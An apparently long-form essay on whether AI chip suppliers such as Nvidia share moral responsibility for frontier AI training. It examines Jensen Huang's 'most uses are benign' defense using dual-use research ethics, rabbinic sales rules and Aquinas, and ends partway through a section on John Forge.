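# The Ethics of Selling Dual-Use Goods: AI Chips and the Defense That Most Uses Are Benign

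## What do AI chip sellers say in their defense?

When asked whether they share responsibility for what their customers build, suppliers of AI chips usually answer that most uses of the product are harmless. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor suited to the arithmetic of AI models. A modern model consists of billions of numbers, and running it means repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an accelerator does thousands at once. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which originally designed them for video games. Scientists also use them to simulate molecules and fluid flow, and businesses use them to process data. The same chips train the most capable AI models, which some people think could cause a catastrophe.

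### The chips and their suppliers

Chip designers include Nvidia, its American rival AMD, Google (whose accelerator is the TPU) and Amazon (whose accelerator is Trainium). Cloud companies install these chips in data centers and rent out computing time, so customers can use thousands of chips without owning any. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle do this, and newer firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius specialize in renting out chips for AI. Nvidia's chief executive says in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Land, power and the building account for about $15 billion to $17 billion of that, and most of the rest is spent on computing, networking and storage.

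Google's position is unusual because it designs chips, rents them out and also trains its own Gemini models on them. If something is wrong with that training, Google is responsible as the developer, not as a supplier. The question about suppliers concerns its role in providing computing power to other developers, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training creates a model. The developer starts with numbers set at random, has the model guess the next piece of a text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make a better guess more likely. Thousands of chips repeat this over an enormous body of text, often for months. Frontier training means developing the most capable models, including the experiments before the final training run. Inference is running the finished model, with its numbers fixed, to answer users or do tasks.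 Answering a single question takes very little computing, but the total for a billion questions is large.

The same chip can usually do either training or inference. Nvidia has tuned successive generations for different jobs. A lecture description reproduced in Video Highlight's *Jensen Huang from NVIDIA on the Compute Behind Intelligence* links the Hopper generation to pre-training, the long first stage of training, and the later Grace Blackwell to inference. But a Hopper chip can also run inference, such as answering customer-service questions, and nobody can tell by looking at a chip which work it will do.

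### The exchange between Huang and Amodei

Chip suppliers defended themselves most plainly in a dispute over sales to China. In January 2026 the US government was easing its ban on exports of advanced AI chips, which would let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to Chinese customers. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, in which Nvidia had by then invested more than $10 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that he called this "crazy" in an interview at Davos. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said, and TechRadar's longer quotation continues, "and bragging that Boeing made the casings."

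In *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview from April 2026, Dwarkesh Patel put Amodei's comparison to Huang and then offered a milder one, that computing power is like enriched uranium, which the United States does not export freely even though it has good uses as well as bad ones. Huang called Amodei's version "lunacy" and Patel's "a lousy analogy." He returned to the subject with a Stanford class in May, saying "There are a billion people with Nvidia GPUs," according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He told the students that he recommends GPUs to them, to his family and to his children, "but I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody."

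Huang's reply has nothing to do with China, although Amodei's objection was to a particular buyer. Amodei doesn't object to selling accelerators to frontier developers in general, since he runs one. He told Jordan Schneider, in an interview for ChinaTalk, that whether companies keep making near-frontier models depends on how many chips they can get, and his concern was with who gets them. Huang answered with a fact about the product and the people who own it. If a billion harmless owners justify selling to a Chinese buyer, they also justify selling to OpenAI, Anthropic or any other laboratory that wants to train a frontier model. The argument therefore applies beyond export policy, and a critic who worries about frontier training in general has to answer it too.

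Huang also makes arguments about China that concern what would happen if a particular sale did or did not go ahead, and these do not depend on whether most GPU owners are playing games. He told Patel that Chinese firms can make adequate chips themselves, so refusing to sell would change little, and that the United States gains when the world's developers build on American hardware. Patel objected that Chinese firms want Nvidia's chips because they are better, which suggests that the sales do make a difference. Huang replied that a buyer with no better choice takes the only one available. He has also said that the Chinese military will avoid American AI technology, although Tom's Hardware cites public documents showing that Chinese universities with close military ties acquired servers containing Nvidia's A100 chips.

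### The argument in premises

Huang did not lay his reply out formally. As an argument about blame it might run as follows:

1. Most uses of AI chips are benign.
2. A seller of goods whose uses are mostly benign does not answer for the harm that a minority of buyers do with them.
3. Therefore, chip suppliers are not complicit in any harm that comes of frontier training.

Call this the general-purpose defense. It goes through only if frontier training belongs to the minority of uses, which the argument takes for granted.

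The claim that most uses are benign is empirical, while the claim about what a seller is responsible for is moral. Once one has decided which uses count as harmful, sales records and data on computing would show whether the first claim is true, but they are not evidence for or against the second. Someone who accepts every figure that Nvidia publishes could still hold that a seller is responsible for a foreseeable harm, however rare. It is also consistent to think that frontier training uses most of the chips and that only the laboratories are responsible for it.

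The empirical claim that most uses are benign is also ambiguous, because "most" could refer to customers, chips, computing power or revenue. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip company has 1,000 customers. Of these, 999 buy a single gaming card each, and one is an AI laboratory that buys 1,000 data-center chips. Each data-center chip has ten times the computing power of a gaming card and costs twenty times as much. The gamers then make up 99.9% of the customers, but they hold just under half of the chips and about 9% of the computing power, and they bring in just under 5% of the revenue.

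Huang's own figures tend to count heads. Besides the billion people with GPUs, he cites 300 million active users of Nvidia's gaming platform, 100 million of them on the Nintendo Switch, in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank. He says there too that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are four of some 1.5 million AI models in the world, many of which deal with proteins, robots or financial data. That is a fair reminder that AI is wider than chatbots. As a measure of use, however, it is a weak one, since a count of models gives a student's small experiment the same weight as Claude. (The head counts do not fit together very well either. Huang told Patel that there are "several hundred million" Nvidia GPUs in existence, which is hard to square with a billion people having one. Nothing much hangs on this,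 because the number is huge on any reading.)

When Huang listed particle physics, drug discovery and other sciences that use his chips, Patel replied that Nvidia was making its $60 billion a quarter from AI, not from pharmaceuticals and quantum research. He added that five giant cloud companies account for 60% of Nvidia's revenue. Huang did not contest the percentage, but said that most of what those companies buy serves outside customers who rent it, and that there are tens of thousands of AI companies. Patel thought the outside customers who matter are Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies. Huang told him that his premise was wrong, and they did not pursue the disagreement further.

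Patel's point about revenue surely defeats the version of the defense in which AI is a sideline to games and science. It does not show that most of the business is frontier training, because AI revenue also comes from inference, and much inference serves people who are drafting letters or checking code. The share of computing power used for frontier training would be better evidence than either man's figures.

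The right unit depends on why the proportion matters morally. If it matters because it would be unfair to deprive innocent people of a useful product, then the number of innocent people is relevant, and Huang is right to count them. If it matters because a seller is not to blame for a trade he hardly profits from, the right unit is revenue. If it matters because of what the seller's goods do in the world, computing power seems the natural measure. Huang has not explained why the proportion matters, so his empirical claim cannot yet be tested.

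Huang has supported this defense with a comparison. When Patel said that chips running a model capable of cyberattacks enable a kind of weapon, Huang answered that "you might as well say it to electricity," or to ordinary processors and memory chips. The implied argument is that if supplying a necessary input made a supplier responsible for the result, the power company would be responsible for nearly everything, which is absurd. Patel replied that the United States does restrict exports of the equipment for making the most advanced memory chips. This is a good reply on policy, but it doesn't answer the moral point, since nobody blames a power company merely because a criminal used its electricity. A defender of the chip suppliers still needs to explain why they are like the power company, and the size of their benign market may not explain it.

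### What complicity requires

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. If a shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife to a stranger who then kills a neighbor with it, the shopkeeper has contributed causally to the killing. Few people would call him complicit, because he had no reason to expect that the knife would be used for anything but cooking. He would be complicit if he sold the same knife to a customer who said he was going to murder his brother.

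The two sales differ only in what the shopkeeper knows about the buyer. The knife is the same, and people still use the overwhelming majority of kitchen knives for cooking. The moral premise of the general-purpose defense is therefore false if it has no limits. A seller can be responsible for a harmful use when he knows that the buyer intends it, even if most uses of the product are benign. The premise needs a qualification, perhaps that the seller has no particular reason to expect harm from this customer. With that qualification, it still matters that most uses are benign, because that is why the shopkeeper may assume the best of a stranger.

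Nvidia relies on something like the qualified version when the law is in question. On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee examined reports that restricted chips had reached China through intermediaries. Senator Tim Scott, the chairman, told Huang that "success does not immunize you from responsibility," according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that his staff evaluate potential sales, conduct due diligence and look for red flags, and that he believes Nvidia has sold no restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them to China. This defense concerns what the seller believed about the buyer, and Huang did not mention a billion users. Export law requires such checks, but a legal duty to make them does not by itself prove a moral one.

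Like the second man in the shop, a frontier laboratory announces what it wants the goods for, but he announces a murder, while people disagree about whether the laboratory is announcing a wrong at all. Amodei has warned for years of catastrophic risks from AI, including that it could help people develop biological or chemical weapons (Fortune, 2026), and others fear that very capable systems could escape human control. Huang calls such fears a "distraction" without a basis in science (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). He has put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero, though only weeks earlier he had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

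The case against the suppliers therefore depends on a separate argument that frontier training is wrong. If it is permissible, a company that sells chips for it is not complicit in any wrong, just as the shopkeeper is not when a customer says he is going to cook dinner. The critic doesn't have to show that training has already caused a catastrophe, since people can act wrongly by taking an unreasonable risk with the lives of others even when no one is hurt, as a drunk driver does who gets home safely.

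If the critic succeeds, the suppliers' dealings with the laboratories will look different from ordinary retail sales. Huang told Patel that the number of engineers Nvidia assigns to AI laboratories is "insane," and that their work often doubles the speed of a laboratory's software. Patel cited reports that Nvidia has invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, and Huang said he regretted not being able to invest in Anthropic sooner. A supplier that improves a customer's software and invests in its business would find it hard to say that it knew nothing of the customer's plans.

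## Does the ethics of dual-use research apply to manufactured goods?

Philosophers have written a good deal about people who supply useful things that others may use for harm, but for the last twenty years most of them have focused on biologists rather than manufacturers. A dual-use good is a product that can serve both harmless and harmful ends. The term comes from export control, as the philosopher Martin Hähnel (2024) notes in *Conceptualizing dual use*, so it first applied to things shipped across borders. Attention moved from technologies and materials to research around 2004, when the US National Academies published a report on biotechnology and terrorism, according to Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*. Work on the ethics of AI hardware often has other concerns. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), for instance, deals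 with sustainability, supply chains and access. How much a chip company can learn from the ethics of research depends on how closely selling a chip resembles publishing a discovery.

### The dilemma in biology

In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) write that a researcher faces a dual-use dilemma when people could use the same research for harm as well as for good. The researcher typically intends only good, but the dilemma arises because of what others might do, such as a terrorist who steals a pathogen or a government that adapts a published method. Miller and Selgelid call these people secondary users because they use the research for a purpose that the original users did not intend.

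Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, gives a tighter definition. An agent faces the problem when three things are true:

1. The agent is deciding whether to pursue a project or policy that is likely to create scientific knowledge or spread it more widely.
2. People could use that knowledge in morally desirable and in morally undesirable ways.
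3. The risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether the agent may go ahead.

Almost anything can be used to do harm, so without the third condition the definition would cover most of science or, with "goods" in place of "knowledge", most of what a hardware shop sells.

Bird flu research is a well-known case of dual-use research. The H5N1 strain rarely infects people, but *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) reports that 52% of the 854 people with recorded infections by 2016 had died. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, made strains that passed through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for influenza in humans. Publishing the methods might help others develop vaccines and spot dangerous mutations in nature, but it might also show a terrorist how to start a pandemic.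 Selgelid recounts the dispute in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), which he edited with Brian Rappert. An American advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out the details of the method. A meeting at the World Health Organization then supported full publication. The board reversed itself in March 2012, partly because the airborne strains had turned out not to be deadly to ferrets, and *Science* and *Nature* printed the papers in full that June.

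Douglas argues against what he calls scientific isolationism, the view that scientists may decide what to investigate and publish without morally appraising the likely uses of the results. His first argument compares scientists to companies that sell goods. Most people, he says, think that an arms manufacturer should consider the risk of misuse before selling to certain kinds of customer. They would think the same of a firm selling components that have mainly innocent uses but can go into weapons, or household cleaning chemicals that can go into illegal drugs. Douglas reasons that knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so we should presume that scientists have the same duty.

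Douglas borrows his standard from manufacturers, so chip suppliers cannot complain that their critics are holding them to one invented for scientists. But he assumes, without much argument, that sellers have this duty, so critics cannot cite him as proof of it, and his paper would do little to persuade a supplier who rejected it. Critics can still use his treatment of excuses, because suppliers offer several of the same ones. The duty is also modest. Douglas asks for a "use assessment", which means trying to work out the likely uses and taking them into account when deciding whether to proceed. A seller who does this may still conclude that the sale is fine.

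### Two meanings of "dual use"

Export officials and bioethicists use "dual-use" differently. In the older sense, a dual-use item has both civil and military uses. The European Union's 2021 export regulation, which Hähnel quotes, defines the term this way and covers software and technology as well as physical goods. In the newer sense, a dual-use item has both good and bad uses. An ethics professor at the University of Pennsylvania, in a letter printed in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* (2018), dates the change to 2001, when Australian researchers who wanted a virus to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated animals. People worried that the same technique would work on smallpox. Both senses are still used, and Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) include both in a single definition.

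Whether a use is military or civil does not determine whether it is good or bad. The letter gives the example of a drug that treats soldiers for post-traumatic stress, which is a military use and plainly a good one. Miller and Selgelid imagine a drug company that releases a pathogen to sell the cure, which is a civil use but a wicked one. According to the letter, a highly lethal virus would even make a poor military weapon because armies could not control it once it was released, though that might not deter an apocalyptic cult.

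The two senses of "dual use" classify the uses of AI chips very differently. When Anthropic or OpenAI trains a model to sell to businesses, it is using its chips for a civil purpose. Someone who sorted uses into civil and military could therefore count nearly all such training as harmless, while a critic who fears a catastrophe would count it as the main danger. An army that uses GPUs to forecast the weather is a military user, but few people would accuse it of misuse. The general-purpose defense needs the newer sense, which separates benign uses from harmful ones, because it claims that most uses are benign, not that most are civil. *The limits of dual use*, the article that the letter answers, recommends that regulators concentrate on specific harmful uses instead of relying on the phrase "dual use". That is good advice for AI chips, where the disputed use is frontier training.

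### What makes a GPU dual-use?

Hähnel distinguishes three views of what makes something a dual-use good. Determinists look to its inherent properties, intentionalists to what the user intends to do with it, and social contextualists to the setting in which people exchange and use it.

A determinist would inspect the chip, and US export rules do roughly this. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they identify advanced chips by total performance, performance density or whether the maker markets them for data centers, though marketing is a fact about the seller, not the chip. An official can apply such a test without knowing who the buyer is, and the University of Manchester's *Who decides what is classed as dual use* tells researchers that export classification ignores the intended end use. But the test can't distinguish a hospital's GPU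 from an identical one in a frontier laboratory. It is also hard to decide where the list should stop. Hähnel remarks that if a potential for harm were enough, lists could extend to knives or computers.

On an intentionalist account, whether a good is dual-use depends on what the buyer intends to do with it. A GPU used in a hospital is harmless, but one bought to break into the hospital's computers is a dual-use good. This account fits the case of a shopkeeper whose customer announces a murder. It fits sales to a frontier laboratory poorly, because the people who run one do not intend a catastrophe, and even their critics accuse them of recklessness rather than malice.

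Hähnel prefers the social view, which he combines with parts of the other two. The philosopher John Forge takes a similar position in *A note on the definition of "dual use"* (2010), where he says one should consider whether people actually have the capacity and willingness to put a thing to bad ends, not just whether they might. A student with one accelerator cannot train a frontier model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 data-center chips would draw more than 25 megawatts. A seller who fills an order of that size learns something about the customer's capacity that inspecting the chip would not reveal.

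Hähnel adds that a party's liability for harm depends on how far it took part in the exchange and how predictable the damage was, which seems right. But one of his conditions for a good to become dual-use is that the user intends to misuse it. Taken literally, that would exclude a well-meaning laboratory that takes unreasonable risks, which is the case in dispute.

Biologists have faced that case too. After the bird flu papers, Evans and colleagues report, the debate widened from misuse by outsiders to accidents in the laboratories themselves. In 2016 the American advisory board concluded that some experiments should not be done, because the risk of an accidental or deliberate release outweighed the benefits. Critics of frontier AI laboratories see them as similar to laboratories that make flu more transmissible. On that view, a chip company is more like the firm that sells the laboratory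 its equipment than the scientist who publishes, and the literature on dual-use research covers such firms much less.

### Knowledge and goods compared

Knowledge and goods also differ in what a supplier can do about misuse. Michael Smithson, a psychologist who wrote a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's book, uses two terms from economics. A good is subtractable if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can restrict access to it. A published paper is neither, which makes it a public good. Any number of people can read the bird flu papers without using them up, and nobody can now restrict access to them. Smithson calls information that a company keeps to itself a toll good, because it is excludable but not subtractable. Private goods are both excludable and subtractable.

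An AI chip is a private good. While one customer's calculation occupies it, nobody else can use that capacity, and whoever has the chip can exclude others, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network or power supply, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out. Chips are also countable and do not copy themselves.

Biologists have argued against controls by contrasting pathogens with fissile materials, the fuel of nuclear weapons. Nicholas Evans, in another chapter of the same book, reproduces a table of these differences from the 2004 National Academies report. Fissile materials are hard to produce and easy to inventory, and they have few civilian uses. Pathogens reproduce, so inventories of them are unreliable, and they have many legitimate uses in medicine. The report concluded that controls on materials could not do for biology what they had done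 for nuclear weapons. AI chips are hard to make and possible to count, like fissile materials, but they have many good uses, like pathogens. The argument against controls rested mostly on how hard pathogens are to contain, so it does not apply to chips merely because they are useful.

Exclusion does get harder when many shops sell a product in small quantities. Evans describes David Hahn, a seventeen-year-old who extracted americium from smoke detectors and thorium from camping lantern mantles while trying to build a nuclear reactor in his mother's potting shed. The lantern sellers could not have known what he was planning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that people could one day pool gaming GPUs for a training run, in which case the shops that sold the cards would be as innocent as the lantern sellers. At present, though, most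 frontier work uses specialized hardware.

Chips also have a short useful life, typically only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new generations, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes, whereas the reader of a paper needs nothing further from its author.

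### Which of the scientist's excuses can a seller use?

A scientist who publishes risky work can appeal to freedom of inquiry and to the value of knowledge. Miller and Selgelid give weight to both and hold that research is permissible unless there is some special reason against it. American policy shields "fundamental research" from export controls as far as possible, as Evans and colleagues describe. They do not think that scientific freedom always wins, and neither does Douglas, who argues that if the value of knowledge outweighed everything else, societies should support healthcare and education only so far as these helped science. Scientific freedom still counts for something, but a chip seller cannot claim it on its own behalf, because delivering a server is not an act of inquiry or speech. The seller might appeal to the customer's freedom instead, and this has some force, since a university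 without chips cannot do certain research. But freedom of inquiry does not ordinarily entitle researchers to a particular company's equipment, and declining to sell someone a microscope is not censorship.

Ignorance is also a weaker excuse for a seller than for a scientist. Douglas says scientists are uncertain about both what they will discover and how others will use it, but does not think this excuses them entirely. A chip company knows what its product does before shipping it, though it may not know what a model trained on its chips will be able to do. The laboratory training the model doesn't fully know either, which is part of what worries the critics.

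The most important difference between goods and research findings is that a seller can refuse one buyer and supply the rest. In the bird flu case, that kind of selective access was hardly possible. According to Evans and colleagues, the advisory board admitted in 2016 that attempts to confine unclassified findings to the people who need them had so far failed. The choice was therefore close to all or nothing, and keeping the methods secret would have hindered vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. The benign uses of GPUs are a strong argument against making Nvidia stop producing them, because every benign customer would lose, but a much weaker argument against making it refuse a particular laboratory, because hospitals and gamers would still get their chips.

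Other customers might even get chips sooner. A chip can go to only one buyer, so in a shortage those that a laboratory does not receive go to somebody else. In 2024, even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets had to wait months or years for large orders, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. But the next customer in the queue may be another frontier laboratory.

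A seller's responsibility can also continue after delivery. A chip company usually cannot take back a chip, just as a scientist cannot unpublish a paper, but it goes on dealing with the customer through repairs, software updates, the engineers whom Huang described and next year's order. If it learns that the customer is doing something seriously wrong, it has to decide whether to continue. Suzanne Uniacke argues in Rappert and Selgelid's book that supplying the means of a harm strengthens one's duty to prevent it. The seller would have to act before a laboratory releases a trained model for anyone to download, because the model is information and, once released, is a public good like a paper. Nothing the seller does about the chips will then recall it.

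In some respects, a chip seller has a better excuse than a scientist who publishes a dangerous method. Publication makes the method permanently available to everyone, so one decision may create the whole risk, while one shipment of chips adds a limited amount to the computing power a laboratory already has. The seller may also have signed a contract, and breaking it wrongs a customer who relied on it. This is a reason to look carefully before signing, but only a weak reason to keep supplying a customer whose project turns out to be gravely wrong, since few people think a promise to deliver goods binds someone to do that.

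Competitors raise a harder problem. Smithson distinguishes a trade-off, in which one agent weighs good consequences against bad, from a social dilemma, in which agents who each pursue their own interest leave everyone worse off. Suppose two chip companies both believe a laboratory's project is dangerous. Using invented numbers, suppose each sale earns the seller 3 units and does 2 units of expected harm to each company, since both are exposed to the danger. Each company is 1 unit better off if it sells, whatever the other does. But if both sell, each gets 3 − 4 = −1, while each would get 0 if both refused.

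Scientists racing to publish can be in the same position. Douglas considers their excuse that somebody else would soon do the work anyway. He replies that the bird flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop certain experiments for 60 days and stopped for a year, although any of them could have continued. He adds that small delays may add up, and that a person may have reason not to join in a collective wrong even if his own part makes no difference.

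Chip companies are arguably better placed than scientists to solve such a dilemma. Smithson notes that repeated dilemmas are easier to solve than one-shot ones because the parties can learn and build trust. A dangerous method only has to become public once, whereas chip companies sell to the same laboratories year after year. There are also few chip companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one. A company with no rival faces a trade-off rather than a dilemma shared with others, and cannot cite competition as a reason to sell. But where there are rivals, competition law may forbid them from agreeing to refuse a customer, which the bird flu researchers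 did not have to worry about.

The excuse Douglas finds most promising is a division of moral labor, in which expert public bodies assess uses and scientists do the science. A chip company could similarly say that it obeys export law and leaves the rest to the government. Douglas accepts such a division only where regulators are doing their part and there is no clear and severe risk. Export law mainly covers what leaves the country, so an export license is no evidence that anyone has assessed frontier training by an American laboratory in an American data center.

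### Designs, software and rented chips

Chip designs are hard to classify as either knowledge or goods. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how Nvidia and AMD leave the manufacture of their chips to other companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea. A design is information, and it is a toll good as long as its owner keeps it secret. If it leaks, people can copy it as freely as a paper, although the copy is of little use to anyone who can't get the chips made.

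A leaked design may do more damage than any single sale if the recipient can build the product from it. Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge plans from his workplace in the Netherlands in 1976, as Evans recounts in Rappert and Selgelid's book, and Pakistan's atomic weapons project grew from the theft. Someone who licenses a chip design should therefore be at least as careful as someone who sells chips, because a design does not wear out and can be used to make any number of chips. They also cannot appeal to the openness of science if they keep the design as a trade secret.

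A software library is a collection of ready-made routines, such as those for multiplying large tables of numbers on a particular chip. If its makers publish it for anyone to download, they are much closer to the scientist than to the shopkeeper, because they cannot withhold it from a frontier laboratory without withholding it from everybody. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Benign uses therefore count for more in defense of an open library than in defense of a chip sale. But engineers who rewrite the library to suit one laboratory's next training run know their customer and could decline the work.

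A cloud company that rents out computing power keeps the chips and can cut off access at any time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that limits on chip sales alone would not cover these rentals.

A comparison with medical data suggests that the supplier's control matters more than whether the product is physical. UK Biobank holds health data, which anyone with a copy could duplicate as easily as a paper. But researchers have to apply to use the data, and *Consent and its discontents* places the biobank's power over dual use at the stage where it approves access. A cloud company has similar power over its chips, though it may know little about what its customers are running, since monitoring their work raises privacy concerns. That ignorance may excuse the company until it learns what a customer is training. It then has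 to decide whether to keep supplying the computing power, whereas a company that sold the same chips outright may no longer be able to stop the work.

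## Is selling a general-purpose chip different from selling a weapon?

When Huang told students that he recommends GPUs to his children but atomic bombs to nobody, he was separating goods made to do harm from goods that people can merely misuse. Moralists drew similar lines long ago. One Jewish rule and one Christian rule bear closely on the sale of chips, though neither draws quite the distinction Huang wanted.

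### Plows, cows and jars

Every seventh year, Jewish law requires farmers in the land of Israel to leave their fields unworked. Whatever grows by itself that year belongs to nobody, and anyone may gather enough of it to feed a household. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, limits what a craftsman may sell to people who might break these rules. In the text on Sefaria, an online library, he may not sell a plow, a yoke or a winnowing fork, but he may sell a sickle or a cart. He must not sell a tool whose only work that year is forbidden, but may sell one that also has a permitted use. In *Mishnayos Sheviis Perek 5 Mishnah 6*, the commentator Bartenura explains that the buyer may want the sickle to reap ownerless grain and the cart to bring it home for his family.

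Farmers use plows lawfully in the other six years of the sabbatical cycle. Bartenura accordingly limits the ban to buyers whom the seller suspects of breaking the sabbatical rules, since anyone else is presumably buying the plow to put away until the year is over. Rabbi Jonah reads the rule the same way in the Jerusalem Talmud, a later commentary on the Mishnah, and the discussion there lets the craftsman sell to a buyer he knows nothing about. The rule therefore depended on both the product and the buyer, since a craftsman could sell a sickle to someone he suspected but could not sell that person a plow.

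The school of Shammai forbade selling a plowing cow to a person known to flout the sabbatical year, while the school of Hillel allowed it because the buyer might slaughter the cow for meat. According to Bartenura's note in *Mishnayos Sheviis Perek 5 Mishnah 8*, the Shammaites thought that people do not slaughter cows fit for plowing. The two schools were therefore arguing about how plausible an innocent use has to be. Hadran's *Avodah Zarah 15* records that Rav Ashi, a later rabbi in the Babylonian Talmud, generalized Hillel's position into a rule that a seller should attribute an innocent motive to the buyer whenever he can, and not otherwise.

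Hillel's rule is generous to sellers. A follower of Hillel might sell accelerators to a laboratory he distrusted because it could use them for inference. But the rabbis cannot have meant that any conceivable innocent use is enough, because they banned the sale of plows even though a buyer could burn one for firewood. And when a wrong use would be very dangerous, it seems better to ask, as the Shammaites did, what people actually do with a plowing cow.

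The Jerusalem Talmud uses a buyer's occupation to infer what he bought an ox for. In the case it discusses, the buyer wants to return the ox because it gores, while the seller insists that he sold it for slaughter. If the buyer was a sharecropper, everyone agrees that he bought it to plow, and if he was a butcher, that he bought it for meat. Rav and Samuel disagree only about a broker, who buys to resell. A translator's note adds that an ox trained to plow usually costs much more than one for slaughter, so the price often settles the matter. The dispute was about refunds, not guilt, but a chip company has the same kinds of evidence about its customers. A laboratory that pays data-center prices for chips is not buying them for gaming. A cloud company is more like the broker, because what its chips are for depends on who rents them.

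The rabbis also considered how much a customer bought. A potter could sell one person five oil jars and fifteen wine jars, because people usually gathered about that much ownerless produce. Jars are harmless in themselves, but someone who wanted forty might be hoarding. The potter could sell any number to gentiles in the land and to Jews abroad, because the sabbatical rules did not bind them.

By the same reasoning, an order for 20,000 accelerators rules out most of the benign buyers Huang often mentions, since no gamer and hardly any hospital needs that many. It does not rule out inference, because a company that answers questions for a billion people also needs a great many chips. The size of an order can show a seller that the buyer is an AI company, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the company will train a new model or run an existing one.

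In the last of these rulings, the rabbis let a seller deal with a suspect buyer even when the circumstances suggest a forbidden use. He may sell the buyer produce in the sowing season, although the buyer could plant the seeds, and change coins for him, although he knows the buyer has workers to pay. Bartenura explains that the buyer may want to eat the produce and spend the coins on something else. The seller may assume an innocent purpose even when he knows the buyer has everything he needs to break the law, but any of these transactions becomes forbidden if the buyer states a forbidden purpose.

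If frontier training is wrong, the rabbis' closing rule forbids selling chips to a laboratory that has announced it will do it, no matter how many other people own GPUs. But the rabbis had an easier case, because plowing in the seventh year broke a law that bound both buyer and seller.

In the Jerusalem Talmud, Rabbi Johanan held that a man who lends his measuring vessel and then finds the borrower using it on a forbidden crop does not have to say anything, and that this is even clearer if he rented it out. A cloud company that rents out chips might cite this ruling against the view that it must reconsider when it learns what a customer is doing. But a measuring vessel adds little to a harvest that is already in, and the offense does not endanger the neighbors. It would be strange to extend the ruling to someone who rents out a truck and then finds the customer filling it with explosives.

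### Aquinas puts swords with the mixed-use goods

In the part of his *Summa Theologiae* printed as New Advent's *Question 169. Modesty in the outward apparel*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas discusses whether makers are responsible for how their products are used. He considers the objection that if it were a mortal sin for women to adorn themselves, the people who make the adornments would sin mortally too. He replies that people who make things nobody can use without sin, such as idols, do wrong because they directly give others an occasion to sin, but people who make things with both good and evil uses do not sin in practicing their craft.

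Aquinas's examples of goods with both good and bad uses are "swords, arrows, and the like," so chips and weapons fall in the same class. Under his rule, neither the chipmaker nor the armorer is at fault. It doesn't matter that a chip is not a weapon, and a chipmaker need only show that chips have some good use.

Aquinas then discusses crafts whose products are mostly put to evil use. He says these crafts are not unlawful in themselves but, following Plato, thinks the ruler should remove them from the state. The general-purpose defense depends on the proportion of bad uses. For Aquinas, that proportion matters to whether a government should allow a trade, but it does not decide whether the maker has sinned. On this view, Huang could be blameless even if most uses of AI chips were not benign, though a government could then be right to shut down his trade.

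Aquinas ends his reply by saying that makers of women's adornments do no wrong "except perhaps by inventing means that are superfluous and fantastic." He also quotes John Chrysostom's complaint that even shoemakers and clothiers need restraint because they have lent their art to lust. A respectable trade can apparently go wrong through the new things it develops. A chip company that developed a product solely to serve a bad end might fall under this exception, though Aquinas qualifies the exception with "perhaps."

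All of this concerns whether a craft is sinful. Selling a sword to a man who has said he plans to commit murder is a separate act. The Mishnah's closing rule covers that sale, but Aquinas's reply does not.

### Forge on things designed to harm

Many people today would be surprised to see swords classed with ordinary tools. John Forge, whose definition of dual use came up earlier, sets weapons apart and claims they are the only artifacts whose primary purpose is to kill. In *Designed to Kill* (2012), he argues that it is wrong to take part in weapons research because its primary purpose is to produce the means to harm others. *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021) discusses how primary purposes differ from derivative and secondary ones. An artifact's primary purpose is what its designer made it to do, which for an assault rifle is to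 kill or injure. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one, as when threatening to use the rifle stops a fight. A secondary purpose arises by chance, as when a soldier cheers up the barracks by putting a flower in the barrel.

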